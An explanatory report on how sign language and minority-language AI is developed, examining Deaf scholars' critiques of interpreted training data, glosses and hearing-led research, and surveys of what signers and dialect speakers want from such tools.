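# Whose preferences count when minority language communities are absent from AI development

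## Minority languages, sign languages and how language AI is made

Language technology is software that takes in or produces human language, such as machine translation, dictation, captioning and chatbots. It works best for a small number of widely used languages, but companies and universities now also build it for sign languages and for the languages of small or Indigenous peoples. The people who build it often belong to neither kind of community. This raises the questions of whose preferences such a system follows and what a community loses when its members had no part in making it. The community may lose knowledge that only its members have, quality in the finished product, the right to decide about its own language, or all three.

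### Sign languages

Sign languages are natural languages that arose among deaf people and those around them. They are not codes for the local spoken language. British and American signers use different sign languages, although English is the main spoken language in both countries. Murray, Hall and Snoddon (2019), in *Education and health of children with hearing loss*, list the levels of structure linguists expect of any natural language, from the smallest units of form to whole conversations, and sign languages have all of them. No universal sign language exists. The World Federation of the Deaf, in its *Frequently asked questions*, counts more than 200 national sign languages and estimates that more than 70 million deaf people belong to signing communities. The United Nations counts more than 300 sign languages among the same 70 million people. No official count exists, so these figures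 indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

In 1880 an international congress of educators of the deaf banned the teaching of sign languages in favour of speech therapy, and scholars began to accept them as languages only after William Stokoe's work on American Sign Language (ASL) in 1960, according to *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Moryossef and colleagues, 2021). *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78 of 193 countries now recognise a sign language in law. It also follows the common convention of writing "deaf" for hearing status and "Deaf" for membership of a signing community and its culture.

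In sign languages, the hands carry only part of the grammar. In many of them, raised eyebrows mark a yes/no question, and a shake of the head can negate a sentence that contains no sign for "not". To say that somebody did something slowly, a signer may slow the movement of the verb. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, a survey of the field by Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026), gives these examples and adds that fixed, dictionary-style signs may make up less than 60 per cent of what signers produce.

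Much of the rest uses space. A signer can assign an absent person to a spot in the air, then point there to refer to her, or move a verb from her spot to another to show who did what to whom. To describe a car crash, a signer makes the handshape for vehicles (linguists call such a handshape a classifier), swerves it and drives it into something. No dictionary lists that movement, but any fluent signer understands it. To retell a conversation between a tall and a short person, the signer shifts to one side and looks down when speaking as the tall one, then shifts to the other side and looks up. Signers can do all this at the same time as other signing, which is how they keep pace with speech. Yin and colleagues report that an ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, but that the two languages convey information at similar rates.

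Most sign languages have no common written form. Linguists have devised several notations, but no signing community has widely adopted one, so signers read and write in another language, usually that of the hearing majority. Developers therefore have no American Sign Language text to download and work from video, which is expensive to store and hard to make anonymous because the face is part of the grammar. Many projects turn the video into glosses, which are written labels, usually spoken-language words, that stand for signs but leave out part of their meaning.

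### Why signers seldom learn from their parents

About 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents. The main reason is genetic. More than half of deafness in newborns has genetic causes, according to *Hereditary deafness carrier screening in 9,993 Chinese individuals*, and the most common pattern is recessive. In this pattern, a person with one altered copy of the gene can hear, but a child of two such people has a one in four chance of inheriting the altered copy from both, according to *About Genetics and Hearing Loss* from the CDC, the US public health agency.

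Few hearing families know a sign language when they have a deaf child, and doctors often advise them against learning one. Murray and colleagues describe a persistent medical preference for cochlear implants and speech alone, even though children with implants who also sign do better in spoken language than those who do not. They estimate that under 2 per cent of the world's 34 million deaf children are exposed to a sign language in early childhood. In the United States, the figure is under 6 per cent, based on a survey of 37,828 students. They acknowledge that the data are thin, but nothing in the data suggests that early signing is common. A child without full access to any language in roughly the first five years suffers what researchers call language deprivation, and learning to sign later cannot fully repair the harm.

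Signers differ widely in when and from whom they learned to sign. In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), five deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers, point out that people who acquired a sign language in childhood are not the largest group in today's Deaf communities. If a project recruits only these people to learn what a signing community prefers, because they are considered fluent, it excludes other signers from the community before asking about its preferences.

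### Minority languages and missing data

A spoken language is a minority language because of its position within a state. The Council of Europe, in *What languages does the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages apply to?*, defines such languages as those that differ from the state's official language and are traditionally used in part of the state by nationals who are outnumbered by the rest of its population. The definition excludes dialects of the official language and the languages of recent migrants. The treaty also covers less widely used official languages, which is sensible because speakers of an official language can still be a minority. New Zealand, for instance, has made both Māori and New Zealand Sign Language official.

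Engineers instead call a language "low-resource" when it lacks the data and tools their methods need, and they use the label loosely. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists research that has applied it to Bengali, Japanese, Arabic and even Chinese, which has 1.2 billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 research papers, found that the term covers four different things: political and economic conditions; people and access to devices; data, linguistic descriptions and software; and agency, meaning a community's say in what gets built for its language and by whom.

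A language can have many speakers or official status and still have little digital support. Quechua has millions of speakers but lacks the resources for good software. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and weaker digital support than Cherokee, which has about 2,000. The usual remedy for scarcity is to collect more data, but this does not by itself give speakers agency. A language could move from "low-resource" to "high-resource" without its speakers making any of the decisions.

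### From the choice of problem to pretraining

Developers make decisions at roughly seven stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, labelling, pretraining, preference learning, evaluation and release. Real projects sometimes return to earlier stages, but they broadly follow this order. The running example is SL2T, a recent product that Google DeepMind describes in *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026). The model translates signing into text, so people can sign to their phones instead of typing.

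A project begins with someone deciding what the system is for. In sign language work, the options include translation, tools for learners, search within signed videos, and documentation of endangered sign languages. Desai and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on software that takes signing as input and found that the main stated motive in 64 of them was barriers between deaf people and hearing society; only a few studied a sign language for its own sake. Research leaders, funders and product managers usually make this decision, often before anyone outside the team has heard of the project. Members of the community can make it too, as when Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee of Google, conceived SL2T.

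The next decision is whose language to record, where, and on what terms. One British dataset contains 1,467 hours of interpreters signing on BBC broadcasts. Most interpreters are hearing and sign differently from Deaf people among themselves. Other teams gather videos from the web or pay signers to record in a studio. Community members can set conditions as well as contribute recordings. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* quotes a project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that had 24 hours of recorded speech. Community members told the researchers that using the voices of speakers who had died would be inappropriate. The team kept 3.46 hours, which made the dataset much worse by engineering standards but respected the community's decision.

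Labelling turns recordings into material a model can learn from. Developers pay or ask people, called annotators, to label data or, later, to judge a model's outputs. Someone has to decide which labels to use, how to instruct the annotators, and what to do with whatever does not fit. Labelling sign language takes a lot of time and people fluent in two languages, so newer projects often skip glosses and pair video segments directly with written sentences. SL2T also works without glosses.

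In pretraining, a language model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model completes text but does not yet answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that such a model also reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in its sources. Developers choose those sources and each language's share of the text. A community outside the company can influence this stage mainly by allowing or refusing use of its material. Sign languages enter text models only through what people have written about them, so a system like SL2T needs data from signing itself. SL2T uses more than 100,000 hours of signing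 in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL, reduced to the positions of points on the signer's body.

### Preference learning

After pretraining, developers show the model sample questions with good answers until it learns to answer questions itself. It can then produce many fluent replies to the same request, so someone has to judge which are better. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests a single practice run, one or two main points to get across, and rest. Neither reply is wrong, but an annotator marks one as better, and the two replies with that mark form a preference pair.

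Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses thousands of such pairs. Annotators compare the outputs, and when several people judge the same ones, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to give the preferred output a higher score. It can score any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the annotators mostly chose the warm reply, the language model will tend to become warmer in other conversations too.

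Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The algorithm trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods are forms of preference learning, and both depend on who marked the pairs. A pair records which reply was preferred but not why, and it doesn't show that a person who would have found the warm reply patronising was never asked.

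Most of the annotators behind the leading models are professionals. Developers buy preference data from specialised vendors; Lambert gives the example of a contract for about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The annotators receive long instructions on what to prioritise. Language models now supply some of the judgments at far lower cost, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sets out what the designers of the process decide: whom to select, what to ask them, how to check their answers, and what to do when they disagree. Members of a minority community could take part as annotators, or they could have a different role, helping to write the instructions or set the rule for disagreements.

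### Evaluation and release

How a system is evaluated determines what counts as good enough. Developers usually evaluate translation into text by automatically comparing it with a reference translation. SL2T scored 70 on one such measure, higher than any earlier published result for that test. There is no agreed measure for computer-generated signing. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues regard human judgment as the best available standard, but deaf signers, interpreters and linguists may apply different criteria, and researchers have not agreed on how well an evaluator must sign. The choice of evaluators therefore largely determines the result. Google DeepMind reports that it tested SL2T in studies with Deaf users.

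At release, the developer decides which languages come first, on which devices, and for which uses. Deaf organisations, interpreters and public bodies could all have a say in these decisions. Translation errors are a nuisance in a train announcement but can injure someone in a medical consultation, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues hold that AI never adequately replaces a qualified interpreter in such settings. SL2T launched in August 2026 on one phone model, translating ASL into English, with other sign languages to follow. Google DeepMind set up an advisory committee of Deaf organisations and experts and wrote an impact report with the committee. The company says affected communities "directly influence our development priorities", but does not say that the committee can stop a release.

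### Present in the data, absent from the decisions

An absent community is a group that a language technology affects but whose members take no part in one or more of the decisions that shape it. A community can take part at one stage and be missing at the next, so calling it absent means little unless one also names the decision.

A community's members may appear in the data even when they have no part in development. One large collection of ASL videos from YouTube shows more than 2,500 signers, but appearing in a video gives them no say in what a model should learn from it. Signers who are deliberately recruited may still have no say. Desai and colleagues describe a dataset, Sem-Lex, whose makers sought out deaf signers of different races and genders but discarded any sign missing from a predefined list. The reverse can also happen, with Deaf advisers helping to govern a system that learned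 its signing from hearing interpreters.

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues contrast deaf people who serve as "consulted users" near the end of a project with those who lead it or shape its methods from the outset. Late consultation can still help. Deaf testers may find that a translation system fails on fingerspelled names or one-handed signing, and the developers may fix it. But if those testers wanted a way to search signed videos instead, they were consulted too late, because others had already chosen which problem to work on.

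## What Deaf scholars object to in sign language AI

Desai and colleagues argue that developers consult Deaf people too late across sign language AI as a whole, not only in individual projects. They say most developers make the same few choices about which problem to work on, whose signing to record, how to label it and which existing models to build on, and that these choices reflect what hearing researchers find convenient or consider important. In their view, the choices misrepresent how Deaf people sign, and adding a Deaf collaborator to a single project doesn't change them, because each new project inherits them from earlier ones. They conclude that Deaf researchers should lead the field and decide what it works on.

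The argument could hold even if every paper were sound. Another translation system may be useful and well made, but if almost everyone builds them, other work goes undone, and a reviewer looking at a single paper has no reason to object.

The five authors deliberately kept their team deaf and hard of hearing. They write that with hearing co-authors, they would have had to choose their words carefully when suggesting that hearing colleagues contribute to the bias. But this choice also left out the people most likely to contest their interpretation, so their counts deserve more weight than their characterisations.

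### From 222 papers to 101

The counts come from a literature review by Desai and colleagues. They searched a server where computer scientists post papers, often before peer review, and found 222 papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language". They kept papers about software that takes signing as input, such as recognition and translation systems. They excluded work on computer-generated signing, studies that dealt only with users, literature reviews, theses and papers in languages other than English, which left 137. They then removed 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, but kept unreviewed papers from 2023 because review might still be under way. Of the remaining 111, they excluded ten that did not fit on closer reading, which left 101.

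Two people then coded each of the 101 papers for its stated motive, its datasets, its labels and any existing model it built on. A third person settled disagreements.

### Communication barriers and sign language gloves

The reviewers acknowledge that deaf people face the barriers to communicating with hearing society that motivated 64 of the papers, but they object to how most of these papers describe deaf people. Many papers present signing as deaf people's natural means of communication and overlook those who never had a chance to learn it. Others blame the lack of a shared language, although deaf signers often read and write the hearing majority's language but cannot hear it. One paper warns of loneliness and mental illness, as if deaf people had no ways of their own to deal with hearing society. Such descriptions exaggerate how much a modest tool can help.

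The reviewers also object that few papers study a sign language for its own sake. Those that do might, for example, label the building blocks of signs or predict how closely a sign resembles what it means. Most translation systems learn to ignore small differences in how people form a sign, though these differences can change its meaning or reflect the signer's identity.

A count of motives cannot show that the proportion is wrong, because signers might want translation as much as researchers want to build it. Atwell and colleagues asked deaf and hard-of-hearing people around the world whether they do. Sign language gloves are the standard example of what happens when developers do not ask signers what they want.

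Sign-language gloves use sensors to turn the wearer's signing into speech or text. Michael Erard's article *Why Sign-Language Gloves Don't Help Deaf People* (2017) dates the idea to the 1980s and traces it to the preoccupations of hearing people. Researchers used data gloves in the 1990s because they captured movement precisely. But the gloves were intrusive and impractical outside the laboratory, and the field moved on to cameras, as Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues recount. Inventors kept making gloves anyway. Two undergraduates at the University of Washington won a $10,000 prize for a pair called SignAloud, and a Deaf writer in the Daily Dot objected that the gloves would contribute little. Mack and Tian describe a similar project from 2018, "Talking Gloves", whose paper did not mention consulting any deaf person. The people who tested those gloves were probably hearing, and they signed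 only letters and numbers.

A sign language glove cannot register the face, torso or mouth, as the science blog Donders Wonders points out, so it misses much of the grammar. Extra sensors might fix that, but the glove would still translate signing for the hearing person without turning the reply into signing, a flaw De Meulder (2025) describes in *Deaf in AI*. De Meulder, a Deaf Studies scholar and one of the review's five authors, thinks this design implies that deaf people's ideas make more sense in spoken form, or that deaf people are not worth talking to. Signers on the team could have pointed out that the glove misses eyebrow movements, but the inventors could then have added a camera and still built a device that signers did not want.

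### Learning to sign from interpreters

The 101 papers drew on 43 public datasets. Sixteen contained only deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors, 11 contained a mixture, and three contained only interpreters. The makers of another 12 did not specify who was signing, and the breakdown omits one dataset. Because people sign differently, it does not make sense to leave the signers unidentified.

The three interpreter-only datasets all come from broadcasts and are heavily used. Of the 60 papers on continuous signing, meaning whole utterances instead of single signs, 41 used interpreter-only data. *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used collection of this kind, PHOENIX14T, which contains about ten and a half hours of German weather forecasts with nine signers.

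Researchers use the term "interpreted data" for recordings of interpreters, mostly hearing, that serve as examples of a sign language. Interpreters on live television have to keep pace with the speaker, and *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026) lists the likely effects: omissions, substitutions, simplified sentence structure, stock phrases, and connections spelled out that the speaker only implied. Television interpreters also cannot see their audience, so they cannot rephrase when a viewer looks puzzled, as a signer in conversation can. Desai and colleagues cite research in which Deaf viewers had trouble understanding the interpreters in some of the broadcasts that developers use as training data.

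Translation software commonly learns from pairs of the same content in two languages. De Meulder finds it unusual that in sign language AI these pairs come from people interpreting on the spot. The makers of the large BBC dataset discuss at length how this distorts the data, but most papers that use such datasets do not mention the problem.

This reliance is partly due to a scarcity of suitable data. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex, two newer datasets of recruited deaf signers, contain only single signs, which are not enough for a system that translates whole sentences.

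### Two signs called PRESENT

ASL has different signs for "present" meaning a gift and "present" meaning now. WLASL, a collection of single signs gathered from several websites, labels both with the gloss PRESENT. A model trained on WLASL to name the sign in a clip learns to give both signs that label. The test counts the label as correct for either sign, so the accuracy score doesn't reflect the model's failure to distinguish them. Any program that turns the glosses into English then has to guess which meaning the signer intended.

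Desai and colleagues found the opposite fault in the same collection. DORM and DORMITORY are separate labels for one sign, so a model can recognise the sign correctly and still give the wrong label.

Better glosses avoid both faults. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex take theirs from a database that separates signs by meaning, with BOW_1 for the hair ornament and BOW_2 for the archer's weapon. Linguists also adapt their glosses to the question they are studying, and often keep them beside the video. AI researchers mostly do neither. Fifty-one of the 101 papers relied on glosses, 30 of them on glosses alone. Hardly any explained how its gloss system worked, and many treated glosses as complete translations. A gloss captures little of a sign that points at or depicts something, such as a swerving car. *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (2025) adds that a written gloss does not show the form of the sign,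 which excludes researchers who do not already sign.

Glosses can also interfere with data collection. Contributors to *JSL-DC* (2026), a dataset of Japanese Sign Language, saw a Japanese gloss next to a reference video. Some might read the word and produce a different sign from the one in the video, so Deaf linguists checked the recordings and kept only those with the same meaning.

An ASL signer would quickly notice the problem with PRESENT, but a developer who sees only English labels has no reason to look for one. A hearing linguist who signs would notice it too, so the example shows that a team needs people who know ASL, but not that Deaf people should lead it.

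Thirty-four papers used pose estimates, which are calculated positions of points on the body. Google's SL2T also works from them. The programs that usually produce these estimates were trained on videos of actions and gestures, where handshapes vary much less finely than in signing. One group of researchers even recommends leaving out the points that capture facial expression, including the eyebrow movements that mark a question. Other papers build on general models of images or human actions. Desai and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models pretrained on human actions recognised single signs no better than chance.

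Later work can inherit such faults without anyone noticing. One paper in the review argued that similarities between English glosses can help a model recognise signs, because signs with related meanings sometimes look alike. Its tests mainly used collections such as WLASL, in which English words determine what counts as a separate sign. The improvement in recognition may reflect a fact about sign languages, or it may only compensate for labels like DORM and DORMITORY.

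### Linguistic subordination to technology

Desai and colleagues fear that Deaf people will end up adapting their signing to the machine, which they call "linguistic subordination to technology". A system trained on television interpreters, or on a narrow group of "fluent" signers, will work best for people who sign the same way. Others may have to repeat a sentence in a form the system recognises, including people who learned to sign as teenagers, Black signers whose signs are missing from dictionaries that favour white people's usage, and anyone signing with one hand because they are holding a bag in the other.

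De Meulder sees a precedent in interpreting. Deaf people already adjust their signing so that interpreters can follow them, and the interpreter is often the main signing model for deaf pupils in mainstream schools. A system trained on interpreters would extend interpreters' influence on how deaf people sign. This is a forecast, since neither De Meulder nor the review measured any change in signing, but the experience with interpreters makes it believable.

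### Interpreting and the erosion of language rights

In Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, where professional interpreting services have existed for more than four decades, policymakers have come to equate access with the availability of an interpreter. De Meulder argues more broadly that AI research has absorbed this assumption, since developers train systems on interpreters and then compare the results with them. Officials who already regard interpreters as costly and hard to organise may then see the software as a cheaper version of the same service.

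De Meulder calls access rights "slippery slope rights" because institutions gradually normalise measures that deaf people at first rejected. Deaf patients objected when hospitals put interpreters on a video link, citing unreliable technology, privacy and the difficulty of building trust. Health care providers now consider the practice acceptable in some situations. AI could similarly spread from station announcements to hospitals and courts. Legal duties can speed this up. European accessibility rules that took effect in 2025 cover broadcasters, and developers cite a shortage of interpreters to justify signing avatars for live television, despite deaf communities' preferences.

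The evidence of erosion is still thin. De Meulder reports anecdotes from some European countries of young deaf adults who increasingly have to rely on speech-to-text apps once they have used up their allotted interpreting hours. Those apps transcribe speech and don't use sign language AI. The video link changed how hospitals delivered interpreting but kept a human interpreter. These cases make it plausible that software will displace interpreters, but they don't show that sign language AI has begun to do so.

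Some deaf people would like to rely less on interpreters. De Meulder recounts meeting a highly educated deaf person who was tired of the logistics, the loss of privacy and the audism (the belief that hearing people, or those who behave like them, are superior). This person hoped AI would free them from these problems but feared the reaction to saying so in public. An app needs no briefing and costs little or nothing. But the people best placed to benefit read and write well and can often still book an interpreter when the app fails. If their enthusiasm persuades a government to cut interpreting services, deaf people with less education and money will lose most. Similarly, developers justify building AI tools by citing an article in which De Meulder criticised interpreting as a quick fix for inclusion.

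Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues rank AI below interpreters in high-stakes settings. De Meulder shares their concern but objects to the ranking because it leaves interpreting as the standard. She would prefer tools that reflect how deaf people move between signed and written languages.

### SignGPT

De Meulder cites SignGPT as a new project with the old faults. The University of Surrey leads it with Oxford and University College London, and it has £8.45 million of British public money to build a system that translates both ways between British Sign Language (BSL) and English. When the universities announced it in January 2025, De Meulder noted that all the principal investigators were hearing and that the data included interpreted BSL.

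The project team accepts much of the technical criticism. Brown and colleagues cite the 2024 review and acknowledge the problems with interpreted data, with glosses and with pose estimates that neglect the face. They want to use collections that linguists have carefully curated more, but annotating video is laborious, and only about 15 per cent of the video in one such collection, the BSL Corpus, has any annotation. The team is therefore building software that proposes labels for people to check. It will use two kinds of gloss, one that groups variants of the same sign and one that records what the sign means in context, which should prevent confusions like the one over PRESENT. The team will evaluate the translations using both automatic scores and the judgments of qualified deaf translators.

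SignGPT's website, *Building Generative Predictive Transformers for Sign Language*, lists an advisory board that includes the British Deaf Association and the Royal Association for Deaf People as well as universities, Microsoft and the BBC. The board provides "ethical oversight" and comments on the initial design and on software before release, but the website mentions no power to veto or redirect the work. In the University of Surrey's grant announcement, *SignGPT* (2025), the linguist Kearsy Cormier says the project will build capacity among Deaf researchers "so they may lead this field in the future". The 2024 review calls for that leadership now. Under SignGPT's published arrangements, deaf translators can report bad translations, but nothing suggests that they can change what the team builds.

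### Why one Deaf collaborator is not enough

Earlier papers urged hearing teams to take on Deaf collaborators. Desai and colleagues consider this essential but insufficient. In their experience, hearing researchers often approach Deaf researchers only after choosing the idea and assembling a team, and sometimes when the paper is nearly written. The Deaf researcher who joins may be the only deaf person involved. There are also far more projects than Deaf researchers. Deaf researchers who tried to join them all would have to neglect their own priorities, and those who decline may feel they are harming their community.

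The five scholars therefore want hearing researchers to let Deaf colleagues set research agendas and take the public roles, and to support them, for instance by taking responsibility for accessibility. They also want everyone in the field to disclose how their background affects their research.

Deaf scholars argue that Deaf researchers should lead sign language AI because of their stake in it as well as their expertise. Some decisions involve trade-offs, such as whether a larger dataset is worth a less faithful picture of how people sign. Deaf researchers may not have the answer either, but they have more at stake in the result. On this argument, they should have the right to decide even if a hearing team could build an equally good product.

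The authors admit they do not fully know which Deaf people should lead. They describe themselves as privileged in education and literacy, and they worry that attention will go to those who already have the most power, or that Deaf leadership will become merely token. They also criticize ASL Citizen, which two of them helped make. The project recruited "fluent signers" from "trusted groups" without defining either term. It also asked contributors to copy a model signer's version of each sign instead of giving their own.

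### What the review leaves open

The review can show that researchers keep making the same choices, but not that they make them because they are hearing. It has no comparison group of Deaf-led papers, and its coding didn't cover whether a paper's authors were deaf or could sign. ASL Citizen is the nearest thing in the review to a test of the argument, and it gives mixed evidence. It had Deaf researchers on its team and it distinguishes signs that WLASL confuses, but it had people copy a model signer because machine learning works better when every example of a sign looks much the same.

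A shortage of usable data may explain as much as hearing status does. Linguists have recorded deaf people conversing with each other, but AI researchers make little use of these recordings because their systems need large amounts of signing linked to text. The Japanese linguist Mayumi Bono makes this point in the University of Surrey's *Sign language AI to focus on real Deaf conversations*. A Deaf-led team would face the same shortage. It might pay for more annotation or choose a problem that needs less data, but without Deaf-led projects to compare, this is a guess.

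The sample is also limited because it ends in November 2023, and 51 of its 101 papers are preprints from that year, which may not have passed peer review. It leaves out computer-generated signing, but including it probably would not weaken the argument. Ni and colleagues, who do cover generation, report that its evaluations concentrate on two datasets. One is PHOENIX14T, so interpreted weather forecasts shape that part of the field too.

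### Which defaults have changed

*Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues, 2025) graded 111 sign language translation papers on whether signers took part in the research, which the 2024 review had not counted.

| Part that signers played | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Supplied recordings or labels | 13 |
| Also assessed the system | 13 |
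| Also took part through national deaf associations | 2 |
| Shared in decisions | 0 |

Lepp and colleagues call their lowest grade "denigration", which is too harsh a word for most of the 83 papers that received it. By their own classification, 79 of these papers had no direct impact on signers, and many simply compared translation methods. The word better fits a study in which 11 hearing people took a three-hour ASL tutorial and then served as the signers in its data. Lepp and colleagues also take the falling numbers down the table as a sign that change is under way. The numbers cannot show this, because they pool papers of different ages from two technical surveys published in 2023 and 2024.

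Researchers are relying less on glosses. Eighteen papers in the 2024 review already translated signing directly into sentences, and Ni and colleagues report that systems without glosses have nearly caught up with those that use them. (They list some systems in both categories, so the comparison is rough.) Subtitles usually replace glosses, but *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (2025), which includes interpreted broadcasts, warns that subtitles transcribe the speech and may differ considerably from the signing on screen. Dropping glosses can also make broadcasts more attractive as data, because they come with subtitles. One recent dataset contains 1,985 hours of Chinese television news.

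Disclosure of who worked on the data has improved in places. The TUB collection states that hearing people did most of the work and that the project included only one signer of a deaf-community language, who uses German Sign Language. *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* states that its annotators are hearing signers. But Ni and colleagues surveyed 120 datasets and found that dataset makers rarely report who the signers are. They propose a standard form for documenting such details, but concede that Deaf communities have not yet reviewed it.

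The choice of research problems seems to have changed less. *9th Workshop on Sign Language Translation and Avatar Technologies (SLTAT 2025)* (2025) reports that ten of the workshop's 30 papers dealt with recognising or translating signing, nine dealt with producing it, and four addressed ethical issues and tested usability with people. This is weak evidence, because a workshop with that title will attract translation papers. *Cripping AI* (2026) still finds a "huge gap" in the use of deaf-led signing practices, and asks whom the field primarily serves when it learns from interpreters.

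A British-Japanese project makes the clearest break with interpreted data. It runs from 2026 to 2031 with about £3.5 million in funding, and will record natural conversations between Deaf people, including how they take turns and clear up misunderstandings. The team will use the recordings to build translation between British Sign Language, Japanese Sign Language, English and Japanese. The University of Surrey describes the team as Deaf and hearing. The principal investigator, Richard Bowden, also leads SignGPT.

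## What signers and minority-language speakers say they want

The Deaf scholars who criticise sign language AI describe themselves as unusually well educated. Other signers may want different things, but few researchers have asked them. The existing surveys are mostly small, have self-selected respondents, and often cover tools that those respondents have never used.

### A worldwide survey with 42 answers

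Atwell and colleagues, all of them hearing, tried to reach deaf people worldwide. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups for Deaf communities and offered the questionnaire in ten written languages. They also promised the World Federation of the Deaf $5 for each of the first 1,000 completed surveys. They received 42 completed surveys between June 2024 and May 2025, 21 from Deaf people, 12 from hard-of-hearing people and nine from hearing people, whom they had not set out to recruit.

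The survey was a global effort, but about half of its Deaf respondents were from North America and only one was from Asia, judging by the countries where they had lived. The researchers simplified the consent form for people less comfortable with written language but did not produce a sign-language version of the survey, so it probably missed many deaf people who sign well but read with difficulty.

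Respondents could tick any number of concerns on a list. The two most common, with 28 ticks each, were hearing people making money from the technology and few deaf people leading or contributing. Among Deaf respondents, 81 per cent ticked the first and 71 per cent the second, while 52 per cent ticked problems with how well the systems work. Only one respondent had no concerns. These results fit the scholars' argument that a good product would not by itself settle the matter. However, the second item combines leading with contributing, so the answers cannot show whether respondents want Deaf people in charge or would be satisfied with Deaf colleagues on a hearing-led team.

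Of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 said sign language technology should be developed, one said it should not, and 11 chose "Other". Some of those 11 explained that their approval depended on who was involved. One would say yes if Deaf researchers took part at every step. Another expected the technology to arrive regardless and thought the only open question was who would lead. The survey's definition of sign language technology also included dictionaries, video editing tools and teaching software, so respondents who said yes were not necessarily endorsing automatic translation.

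The survey also does not settle whether signers want translation as much as researchers want to build it. Twelve of the 21 Deaf respondents ticked translation as a benefit, while over 80 per cent ticked "greater availability of services". Hearing respondents ticked translation more often, at 67 per cent, though that was six people. Atwell and colleagues take the Deaf respondents' lower figure for translation as a sign that hearing researchers overemphasise it, but a service that is available at the last minute could well be an automatic translator. The researchers did not ask anyone to rank the benefits or say which tool they would build first.

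### Train stations, hospitals and courtrooms

Interviews with deaf people in Europe show in more detail where AI might be welcome. Frankie Picron, the executive director of the European Union of the Deaf, and two colleagues published them in 2024, and De Meulder summarises the results. The interviewees considered medical care, education, live broadcasts and legal proceedings high-stakes. They leaned towards AI for short, one-way, unplanned messages of little consequence, such as a change of railway platform, and towards an interpreter for long or two-way exchanges arranged in advance, such as a court hearing. De Meulder does not give the number of interviewees, so the interviews are better evidence of which distinctions matter to people than of how many people make them.

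The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) and the international interpreters' association WASLI had already made a similar distinction in their *WFD and WASLI Statement on Use of Signing Avatars* (2018), which covers public authorities' use of computer-generated signing figures. They objected to avatars for anything live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, such as news, emergency announcements and political announcements. They accepted avatars for fixed, pre-recorded information in places like hotels and stations, provided that deaf people had advised on the signed sentences.

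One of the two signatories represents interpreters, who have a professional interest in the answer. Some of the statement's reasoning is also out of date. It notes that avatars work in only one direction, from speech to signing, but products such as Google's SL2T now translate from signing. The condition that deaf people act as advisers does not depend on the state of the technology, and neither does the federation's argument in its *WFD input to the Human Rights Council report* that new technology "cannot be an excuse" for obstructing the provision of human interpreters. The same document welcomes digital tools in the bilingual education of deaf children.

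The British Deaf Association (2025) says it is neither for nor against AI that uses British Sign Language. It thinks such AI could make many more government and company websites available in the language, and it wants deaf signers to be the main decision-makers on all matters concerning it. It asks where the profits will go and who gave permission for the recordings. It also objects to developers prioritising translation from English into British Sign Language, which assumes that deaf people mainly need access to what the English-speaking majority says. The association regards this priority as a political choice, although non-signers tend to see it as the natural place to start.

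*Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the European Union of the Deaf, lists acceptable uses, sets out ethical principles, and proposes a "Deaf Digital Law" to secure language rights online. Who may speak for a whole community is a separate problem, but these organisations and the survey respondents both say they will accept the technology under certain conditions, including that deaf people help make it.

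### Dialects, creoles and spellcheckers

Surveys on spoken minority languages have reached more people. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a regional language, about how useful they would find various tools.

| Tool | Would find it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands the dialect | 71% |
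| Dictation from spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for the dialect | 25% |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 25% |

Respondents preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that produce it, and several feared that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Spellcheckers were opposed by 59 per cent. Some of these opponents spell words as they are pronounced locally and did not want software to impose an arbitrary standard. A developer who started with the most widely used language tools in the European Union, which are translation, search engines and spellcheckers, would have started with tools that these respondents ranked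 fairly low.

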